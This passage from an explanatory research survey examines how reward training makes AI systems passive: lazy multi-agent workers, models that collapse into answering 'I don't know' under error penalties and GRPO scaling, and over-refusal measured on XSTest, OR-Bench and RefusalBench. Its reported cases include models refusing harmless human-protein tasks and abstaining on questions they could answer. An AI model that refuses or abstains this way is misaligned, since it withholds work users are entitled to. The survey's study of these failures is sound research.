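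Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training objective. ReMA divides each run's contribution to the update by its number of turns to stop long runs from dominating. If two runs earn the same positive advantage, each turn of a two-turn run gets three times the weight of each turn of a six-turn run. Runs with blank or copied messages had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so the researchers conclude that training favoured them. This bias would come from the objective and wouldn't require any noise.

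Dividing by the number of turns makes the penalty per turn larger in a short failed run than in a long one, not smaller as Zhang and colleagues write. Suppose short and long runs both succeed half the time, with an advantage of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Each turn then receives +1/2 or −1/2 in a two-turn run and +1/6 or −1/6 in a six-turn run. Both average to zero, so the division favours neither. It would favour blank replies if short runs succeeded more often, perhaps because the planner had already solved the problem and the worker had nothing to add. The worker could then learn to give blank replies even on problems where the planner needed help.

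Their experiments suggest that the division matters but isn't the only cause. Removing it reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it, so they added a reward for influence and trained the worker to discard its earlier work and restart when necessary. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, the full method solved 52.3 percent. Restoring the division lowered this to 47.9 percent, and dropping the influence reward instead lowered it to 45.3 percent. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how much the worker contributed. Adding scores from a second model that judged each step didn't help, because training collapsed after about 30 steps.

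Removing the division also gives long runs more weight. In an example from *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a model completed a household task in 14 turns on one attempt and failed it after 50 turns on another. If every turn counts equally, the failure has about 3.6 times the weight of the success.

No one appears to have directly replicated or rebutted the turn-count explanation, but a similar failure has a different proposed cause. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three language model agents to answer questions. One agent decided whether the team needed more evidence, another searched for it and the third wrote the answer. In one of four settings, where each agent was a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the team learned never to call the search agent. It scored 28.0 on average, compared with 42.1 for a single model trained with the same method.

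Feng and colleagues blame unstable updates. Ordinary GRPO subtracts one average reward, μ, for the whole team and divides by one standard deviation, σ. An agent that works mainly in unusually hard or easy runs has its own average, μ_k, and its own standard deviation, σ_k. The typical squared size of its updates is then larger by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

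For example, if the team succeeds in 90 percent of runs but in only half of those that use the search agent, the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. When the researchers used each agent's own average and standard deviation instead, the score in the failed setting rose from 28.0 to 43.8.

This is some of the best evidence that noisy updates can cause inaction, since changing a baseline reduces variance without changing the average update. But the researchers also changed the standard deviation, which alters how fast each agent learns relative to the others. The improvements in the other three settings were much smaller, between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The noise also came partly from how the algorithm scaled the rewards, not just from an unpredictable partner.

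The search result also shows that a team can become passive without the step that Zhang and colleagues blame, dividing each run by its number of turns, because Feng and colleagues' training objective doesn't include it. On mathematics problems, Feng and colleagues' ordinary two-agent training did slightly better than training one model alone, whereas the ReMA pair did worse than a single model, averaging 52.0 percent over seven tests compared with 55.1. The two experiments used different models and roles, so the comparison can't settle what caused the difference.

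Some developers reward delegation directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 helper agents, and its developers gave it extra reward for running helpers in parallel and for making sure they finished. They reduced both bonuses to zero during training. A permanent bonus for using helpers could teach a model to start helpers that do no useful work.

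### Learned helplessness in animals

A lazy agent may look like an animal that has given up. In the 1960s, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received exactly the same shocks as a partner in the first but couldn't stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most dogs from the first and third groups learned to do this, but those from the second group did not. Seligman and Maier called this *learned helplessness*.

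They originally proposed that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, express this in terms of the chance of an outcome if the animal acts and the chance if it doesn't. When the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a more recent review, still describes helplessness as learned from failed attempts to escape.

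Maier and Seligman have since reversed the explanation. They now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, which activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, and that animals learn control. In male rats, a region at the front of the brain detects that an action works and then inhibits those cells. When researchers activated this region with a drug during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally. When they silenced it in rats that could stop the shocks, those rats became passive too, even though they still learned to stop the shocks. Control didn't give female rats the same protection.

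Like the dogs, an assistant with a noisy partner must compare what happens when it acts with what happens when it doesn't. The similarity is otherwise limited because the dogs had no control during the first stage, whereas the assistant's actions affect its reward. If they didn't, its average policy-gradient update would be zero, and it would have no reason to prefer doing nothing. The revised theory fits even less well, because an untrained assistant usually starts by acting more or less at random and becomes passive only through training.

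The dogs' helplessness wore off after two or three days, whereas a trained network stays passive until further training changes it. Early experience of control protected male rats against later helplessness, but the follower in *ColorGrid* that had first explored without penalties still stopped collecting blocks once the penalties rose.

### Applying the four tests

| Test | Maze agents | Planner and worker | Search team |
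|---|---|---|---|
| Did the null action pay better early in training? | Probably, if exploration hindered the partner | Unclear: lazy runs were shorter, but that doesn't mean they earned more | Unclear |
| Can the agent do the task? | Yes, when both agents share weights | Yes: the untrained worker contributed | Probably, since the same models did well with different scaling |
| Does less noise restore action? | No clean test | No clean test | Probably, though the fix also changed the relative size of the updates |
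| Did the inaction arise during reward training? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three systems became passive during reward training, but the evidence suggests different causes. The maze results fit a loss in average reward, the search results fit unstable updates, and the way the objective weighted short runs may have affected the planner and worker.

Researchers could separate two of these causes by training the Minecraft assistant with simulated people whose skill and predictability vary independently. If the assistant gives up because it hinders a skilled partner, it should stay more active with a weaker one. If the partner's noise is the cause, the assistant should stay more active with a predictable partner, however skilled.

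## Language models trained to say "I don't know"

A language model that answers factual questions has no partner, and its user's goal is usually clear, but the model is uncertain whether its answer is right. Its null action is to abstain with a short reply such as "I don't know". Developers choose the reward for abstaining, and depending on their choice, training can produce a model that never abstains or one that always abstains.

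### Why guessing pays

On most tests, a correct answer earns 1, and errors and abstentions both earn 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model marked this way to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 68 on average, and 32 of its answers are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each error, guessing would score 36.

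Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that models still guess like this after post-training because developers tune them to do well on tests that give no credit for saying "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks of this kind, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

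Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the training rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number. One model with 7 billion parameters declined 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. Across all four models and three test sets, the trained models declined at most 16 percent of unanswerable questions and usually 1 percent or less.

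Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. After this training, three of the models declined to answer between 70 and 99 percent of the unanswerable test questions, but the smallest model changed much less. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though by up to 10 points on one test of 40 problems.

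When half of the training problems were unanswerable, declining everything would have earned 0.5 per problem, more than any model could earn by answering everything. One of the models could nevertheless tell the two kinds of problem apart. It declined about 95 percent of the unanswerable problems and still solved about 45 percent of the answerable ones, down from 55 percent. An incentive to decline everything therefore doesn't always produce a model that does so.

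### How error penalties can silence a model

The obvious way to discourage guessing is to penalize errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −λ and an abstention earns 0, Chow's rule gives the chance of success above which the model should answer. Che and colleagues found that a model trained with a policy gradient can learn to abstain on every question instead of learning this rule.

In their analysis, a number z sets the probability p that the model answers a question. The average update to z is proportional to p(1 − p)m, as for any learner that chooses between acting and a null action worth 0, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the average score for answering a question with a chance q of success. The collapse requires three conditions:

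- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decisions on different questions all depend on one limited confidence signal.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

For example, suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which makes Chow's threshold 0.82. The model has a 0.25 chance of being right on 80 percent of the questions and a 0.95 chance on the rest. Answering a hard question scores −3.1 on average, and answering an easy one scores 0.7. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.145 per question overall, while answering everything averages about −2.4.

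If each question had its own z, training would push z up for the easy questions and down for the hard ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to Chow's rule. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, which they represent as

$$z = c_0 + c_1\phi$$

Here φ is the model's confidence signal for the question, a number between 0 and 1, while c₀ and c₁ are the same for every question. At first the signal does a poor job of separating easy questions from hard ones. There are more hard questions, and answering them loses more points, so training lowers c₀, which also lowers the chance of answering the easy questions.

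The model could still answer the easy questions by increasing the magnitude of c₁, which gives confidence more weight. Because φ can't exceed 1, this would take a large change in c₁, but in the analysis c₁ grows only logarithmically with training time. The simulated model recovered much sooner with an unbounded signal.

Abstaining earns a reward of 0 on every question, whether or not the model's answer would have been right. A model that abstains on nearly every question therefore learns almost nothing about which ones it should answer.

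The average reward rises throughout the collapse. It starts negative and approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the loss. A developer who watched only the reward curve would see steady improvement. The model does eventually start answering more often, because it gradually shifts its few remaining answers towards easier questions until they earn enough reward to push p back up. This can take far longer than a normal training run.

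Che and colleagues simulated the process with questions on which the model had either a 0.9 or a 0.2 chance of success. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers and a strong confidence signal, the best policy would have answered 46.9 percent of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. With a penalty of 1, the policy did not collapse, because the average chance of success was 0.55 and answering every question gained points.

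### Why the KL anchor doesn't prevent it

A KL anchor ought to protect a model that starts out answering nearly everything. With the anchor, the average update to z for one question is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(z - z_0)\,\big]$$

where z₀ is the starting value of z and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. As the model stops answering, the anchor's pull weakens along with the push from the reward.

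Suppose the model at first answers 88 percent of questions, so z₀ is about 2. By the time it answers 1 percent, z has fallen to −4.6. With β = 0.01, the anchor's term in the brackets is then 0.066, while the average score in the example above is −2.4. Che and colleagues calculate that an anchor this strong would halt the decline in their simulated model only at an answer rate of around 10⁻¹³.

The total penalty is also small. A model that started by answering 88 percent of questions and now declines all of them has a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while declining raises the score by about 2 points in the example. An entropy bonus weakens in the same way. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work better, because that penalty grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero, but standard RLHF doesn't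 use it.

### How GRPO replaces the penalty

Che and colleagues found that the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group can erase the penalty the developers chose. Suppose one reply in a group of G attempts an answer and earns r, while the others abstain and earn 0. The group's average is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the attempt is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}\,/\,G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

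In a group of eight, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 4.5 or 9. The model trains as if the penalty were 1, so the threshold for answering drops to a 0.5 chance of being right. If the developers intended a penalty of 4.5, training encourages answers that have a 0.5 to 0.82 chance of being right, even though these lose points on average under the developers' own rule.

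This happens only when the model rarely answers, at rates well below 1/G, where G is the group size. At higher rates, GRPO distorts the speed of learning but keeps the intended threshold. For a question in the contested range, the two effects can balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, so the group size, an engineering choice, determines how often the model abstains.

When every reply in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and the question produces no update. At an answer rate of 0.1 percent, 99.2 percent of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Some developers discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that discarding them doesn't change the average effect of the reward per sampled reply, so training reaches the same collapse after the same number of samples.

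### The experiments on language models

Che and colleagues tested their account on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. The model first had to choose between a marker for answering and a marker for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each. In the training mix, 80 percent of the questions were ones the model got right 15 to 35 percent of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90 percent of the time. They used a method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not have caused the results.

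The researchers tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. For the smaller model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The researchers made it answer each question 256 times, and in each run at least 432 of the 500 questions were statistically certain to be above Chow's threshold at every check.

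A paired set of runs left out the reward updates from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so it was the updates from the hard questions that had made the models stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the models that had stopped answering had a reward gradient of zero and an anchor gradient below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the comparison run was 108.

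The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious. When offered the option to abstain, it answered only 51 percent of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed into abstaining within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average reached only 0.65 because the model still abstained on many questions. These results come from a single run. Steps differ in size between experiments, but Shi and colleagues trained for only 200, so a run of that length could easily end while the model was still abstaining.

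The proofs cover a simplified decision rule and don't extend to a full network that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments used such networks, so they are stronger evidence about real models. But they were narrow. They tested one model family, used a training mix designed to make always answering a losing strategy, and required the model to first choose whether to answer, which ordinary chat models don't have to do.

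### Learning confidence first

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system shows the answer only if c is above Chow's threshold.

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 0.3 and the model reports 0.9, the slope of the average reward with respect to c is 2(0.3 − 0.9) = −1.2, which pushes c down strongly. No factor of p(1 − p) shrinks this slope, because the model always answers and every answer is marked right or wrong.

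The bonus α for correct answers keeps the model from gaining by getting worse at hard questions and admitting it. Without the bonus, an honest model would earn 0.79 on average with a 0.3 chance of success, but 0.91 with a 0.1 chance. With α = 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 to rule out this incentive at every chance of success.

In three runs with the smaller model, coverage rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The single run with the larger model ended at 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy. The starting coverage of 47 percent was too low, since the model could answer more than nine in ten of those questions. Most of the remaining error came from reading the confidence out of the network.

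That readout is the least tested part. Che and colleagues computed c from the model's internal state with a small extra component. They did not test whether a model can learn to state c in words, and they cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

Davidov and colleagues similarly separate estimating correctness from deciding whether to abstain, but without retraining the language model. They train a small network of roughly 10,000 parameters on the model's internal state to estimate whether an unfinished solution will end in a correct answer, and stop the model when the estimate falls below a threshold. On a set of olympiad problems, one model solved 16 percent when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90 percent of its attempts, 64 percent of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34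 percent for the other abstention methods they tested. Because the language model never receives a reward for abstaining, it can't collapse in the way described above. This separation also lets developers change the threshold without training again.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Many developers prefer to keep abstention as an action and adjust its reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using GRPO to train models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error.

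| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of success exceeds | 2-billion model abstained | 4-billion model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The difference between the models fits the condition that answering every question must earn less than abstaining for a model to learn to stop answering. Before training, and without an option to abstain, the smaller model was right 46.8 percent of the time, so answering everything earned it −0.06 per question. That is less than the reward for abstaining in the last two rows, where it abstained on most or all questions. The larger model was right 67.5 percent of the time and would have earned 0.35 per question by answering everything, more than the reward for abstaining in any row.

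However, the smaller model was nearly right to decline every question. When abstaining earned 0, it answered 21 percent of the questions and got about 15 of every 21 right. If it had been equally selective when abstaining earned 0.3, it would have scored about 32 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for declining everything. The test had only about 100 questions, too few to distinguish those scores.

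Their results on mathematics problems show a clearer case of learned passivity. They first trained the 2-billion-parameter model by imitation to say "I don't know" to every problem it had got wrong. After reward training that gave zero for abstaining, it declined 96 percent of the problems and solved 2 percent. The same starting model, trained without the imitation stage and with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, declined none and solved 66 percent. With errors scored at −1, the second model would average 0.32 per problem, while the first averaged about zero. Imitation probably started the passivity, and reward training made it worse.

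*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained models using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and the models kept answering. For an 8-billion-parameter model with access to retrieved documents, training reduced errors on the CRAG benchmark from 43.5 to 19.4 percent of questions and raised correct answers from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. The trained model abstained on the remaining 24 percent. When training penalized abstentions as much as errors, the model almost never abstained, and 39.5 percent of its answers were wrong.

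Che and colleagues offer two reasons why this training didn't collapse. With a penalty of 1, GRPO's distortion changes nothing, and with retrieved documents, answering every question may have gained points on average. The second reason fits the CRAG result, since the untrained model gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones. It fits less well with another of Wei and colleagues' results, in which a 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval was right on 30.6 percent of CRAG questions and wrong on 48.1 percent before training. If the training questions were about as hard, answering every question lost points on average, yet the trained model still answered a third of the CRAG questions and got 24.9 percent of the full set right. Apparently it could tell which questions it knew, so the hard questions didn't stop it from answering the others.

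*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rewards but adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in its group that were right. When three of four attempts are right, each abstention's advantage falls by 0.5, and when all attempts are wrong, it rises by 1. This discourages abstaining on questions that the model can answer. But the correction needs at least one attempted answer in the group, so it disappears if the model has already stopped answering, and it would be better at preventing a collapse than reversing one.

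The measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues report that, compared with the plain rewards, the correction improved the quality of abstention on 17 of 31 datasets, based on one training run of 20 steps. A weaker version of the correction made both abstention and accuracy collapse.

### When abstaining pays more than an error

Even a tiny reward for abstaining can lead a model that hasn't learned its task to abstain almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Errors earned 0. The model learned to answer 49 percent of the questions correctly when abstaining also earned 0, but when abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained on 99.9 percent and got none right. It therefore earned about 0.05 per question, although the policy learned without a reward for abstaining would have earned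 almost 0.5.

The model in this experiment started without any training in search. When it was first trained to imitate 5,000 worked examples, it abstained only 24 percent of the time, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, and still got 49 percent right. Early failure therefore seems to be part of the cause of abstention. The same is true for a learner whose first attempts lose points, although no attempt in this experiment could earn less than 0.

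GRPO's scaling probably added to the problem. If one reply in a group of eight earns 0.05 for abstaining and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. So whenever every attempt to answer a question fails, the small reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one.

To avoid the collapse, Zhang, Fan and colleagues set a different abstention reward for each question. They estimate the chance of success, s, with a model trained without abstention, and set the reward for abstaining to 1 − s^γ. A smaller γ encourages the model to answer. For a question with s = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 when γ = 1 but only 0.21 when γ = 0.2, so a model with a 0.3 chance of being right should answer in the second case. They also lower the abstention reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected. If it abstained on every question, the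 reward would fall to −1, which is worse than the reward for any wrong answer.

With γ = 0.2 and no imitation stage, the model abstained on 25 percent of the questions and answered 46 percent correctly. With the imitation stage, it abstained on 19 percent, and 66 percent of the answers it gave were right, up from 56 percent without an abstention reward. This scheme counters collapse more directly than the others that keep abstention as an action. It requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate s, and the researchers tested it on only one model size.

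*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones in the training data. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" scores 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what information is missing. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model declined 36.2 percent of answerable questions when trained without the penalty for needless abstention, and 20.4 percent when trained with it. The second figure is close to the 18.8 percent it declined before this training. With the penalty, training also raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4 to 68.1 percent.

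This penalty discourages widespread abstention if most of the training questions are answerable, but it also restores the incentive to guess. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a guess scores at least 0 and admitting ignorance loses 1. Liang and colleagues therefore teach a model to recognize questions that nobody could answer from the information given, rather than to recognize the limits of its own knowledge.

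### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests leading models on factual questions with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model guessed wrongly divided by the number it didn't answer correctly, which includes those it declined to answer.

In the firm's figures for October and November 2026, this rate ranged from 4 to 59 percent among leading models at the settings tested. If two models each answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, the one with the 59 percent rate would give about 30 wrong answers and the one with the 4 percent rate would give two.

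A low error rate can't show that the abstentions were warranted, because a model that declined every question would score 0 percent. To find out, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

The rates help show when an error penalty would be risky in training. With a penalty of 1, a model that guesses at a rate h loses points overall unless its accuracy exceeds h/(1 + h). That threshold is 37 percent for a rate of 59 percent, and 4 percent for a rate of 4 percent. When the benchmark launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero with this penalty. Che and colleagues infer that training with the same penalty would at first have pushed the other models towards abstaining. They assume that each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, which may not hold for models that also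 decline for other reasons.

### Average penalty or noise?

In the main experiments by Che and colleagues, abstaining earned more reward than the average attempt from the start, because they designed the training mix that way. The models could still do the task when forced to answer. The abstaining also began during reward training, at least in the smaller model, which had answered almost every easy question beforehand. The results are therefore clear on three of the four tests of cause. The case is less clear for the mathematics model trained by Jha and colleagues, because it first learned to abstain by imitating examples.

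The evidence suggests that reducing noise wouldn't get the models to answer again. Che and colleagues' simulations follow the exact average update, with no random rewards or sampling, and the simulated model still stops answering. Removing the rewards for hard questions did get the real models to answer again, but it removed both the average loss and the noise from those questions, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects.

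Jha and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Increasing the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to 0 raised the smaller model's abstention rate from 7 to 78 percent, while correct answers still earned 1 and wrong answers −1. The change made abstaining more attractive without making the outcome of answering less predictable.

Noise can still make the problem worse. When answers become rare, whether the model recovers depends on a few lucky or unlucky attempts, and GRPO gives each of them too much weight. Automatic marking also adds errors. Che and colleagues checked their results by hand and found that the marking program had rejected correct answers in 5 to 13 percent of attempts on the hard questions but had almost never accepted wrong ones. These errors lower the average reward for answering as well as adding noise. In this case, correcting them made too little difference to change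 whether answering every question lost points.

A direct test on a real model would take fairly little extra work, because Che and colleagues already estimate each question's chance of success from repeated attempts. They could give every attempt its expected score instead of 1 or −λ, which would keep the average penalty the same. If the model still said "I don't know" to the easy questions, noise in the outcomes could not be the main cause.

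The experiments also show that a model can learn passivity even on questions it answers well. Che and colleagues' smaller model could answer the easy questions almost perfectly before reward training began, but it stopped answering them within ten training steps because it did badly on other questions in the same training mix. A chat model may similarly learn to refuse requests it can handle if the same training penalizes its attempts at other kinds of requests.

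## Refusal of harmless requests

A model that over-refuses may know the answer but declines because it treats a harmless request as harmful. This differs from abstention, where a model declines because it lacks knowledge. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example "How to kill a python process" in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Stopping a program is a routine task, but the wording resembles a question about killing an animal.

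Such refusals could arise because training a model to refuse harmful prompts also affects its replies to similar harmless ones. Developers may also penalize harmful answers much more heavily than unnecessary refusals. Or noisy rewards may lead the model to refuse because the score for a refusal hardly varies. Only the last would be the mechanism that Laidlaw and colleagues propose for their building assistant.

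### How often models refuse

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that sound dangerous and counting how many it refuses. They also include harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

Many studies count refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this method with the verdicts of two language models that judged every reply. Over 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8 percent by the phrase search and 20.9 percent by the judges' verdicts, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which declined in a more conversational way, the phrase search missed refusals, giving a rate of 7.0 percent compared with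 the judges' 11.5 percent.

The results also depend heavily on the prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 real messages to chatbots from the WildChat collection. Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 on several sets of prompts that other researchers had labelled harmless.

| Prompts | Models | Refused |
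|---|---|---|
| WildChat: ordinary messages | 3 | 2.3–4.3% |
| XSTest: 250 hand-written prompts that sound dangerous | 6 | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard: 1,319 machine-written prompts that strong models find difficult | 6 | 6.2–32.8% |
| FalseReject: 1,187 newer adversarial prompts | 6 | 15.2–45.2% |

Some of the WildChat messages may have been harmful, so a few of those refusals were probably correct. OR-Bench-Hard overstates how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests, because its creators selected difficult prompts. A low score on one test also doesn't guarantee a low score on another. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found no clear relationship between models' results on XSTest and on its own harmless prompts.

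Developers report low refusal rates for harmless requests on their own tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

### The same task with different proteins

Refusal rates are much higher in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set asks for the same kind of work on a human protein, on a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and on a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. If a model refuses the human version, the danger of the target can't be the reason.

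They also wrote 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse. In May 2026, eight of the 19 models they tested refused at least 95 percent of these. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* website later added a ninth model that did so, Claude Opus 4.8, although two of the three judges that classified its replies were different from those used for the other eight. These nine models refused between 3 and 91 percent of the prompts about human proteins.

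| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or regulated organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 32–33% | 91–92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

A refusal in the last two columns isn't necessarily right, since those prompts also describe legitimate research. But the first column shows that models that all reject clearly dangerous requests can differ greatly on harmless ones.

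Some refusal patterns are hard to explain by risk. GPT-5.5 refused work on human proteins slightly more often than work on dangerous pathogens. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them about human proteins, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so the change had no measurable benefit on this benchmark. Refusals of work on human proteins also varied by task. Across the four Claude models in the May test, the refusal rate was 10 percent for predicting a structure and 84 percent for designing an enzyme.

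### Refusals by filters

Some of these refusals come from classifiers that developers run separately from the chat model, which can block a request before the model answers or stop an answer partway through. Every refusal the Claude models gave to Weidener and colleagues' 15 dangerous prompts came from this kind of filtering. Almost all the models' refusals in the main test also carried the same reason code, which suggests a fixed policy more than case-by-case judgement.

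For Claude Opus 5, Jordan counted the prompts that a classifier stopped separately from those the model itself refused. Of the 7,664 prompts, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so the classifier accounted for half of the refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, it accounted for almost three-quarters.

Filters can change faster than models. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 had refused nearly 100 percent of the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given by the testing firm Vals AI. By August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. A Fable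 user may therefore be refused an answer that an approved Mythos user would get from the same model.

When a filter blocks a request, the chat model's own training can't be the cause. But the filter may have learned to confuse similar prompts, since such filters are usually trained on labelled examples.

### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

A simplified example shows how training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it more likely to refuse harmless ones. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is the sum of one weight for each phrase in the prompt. Developers train it to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?", and the update raises the weights of "how do I", "kill" and "my neighbour" by one unit each. The tendency to refuse rises by three units for that prompt, two for "How do I kill a Python process?" and one for "How do I bake bread?"

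Training the model to answer the bread question would lower the weight of "how do I" but leave the weight of "kill" unchanged. Only training on harmless prompts that contain "kill" would correct that weight.

In a real network, the effect of one small training step on another prompt is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\phi \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

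Here x is the harmful prompt in the training data, x′ is another prompt, η is the step size and φ is the network's parameters. The product is positive when the same changes to the parameters make refusal more likely on both prompts. The formula contains no reward, so noisy rewards can't cause the effect.

Lu and colleagues break this product into factors and track the one that measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts. They apply the analysis to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 20,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The two larger models gave safe replies to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20 percent. Early in the smallest model's training,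 the probability of a refusal reached about 10 percent even for an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form.

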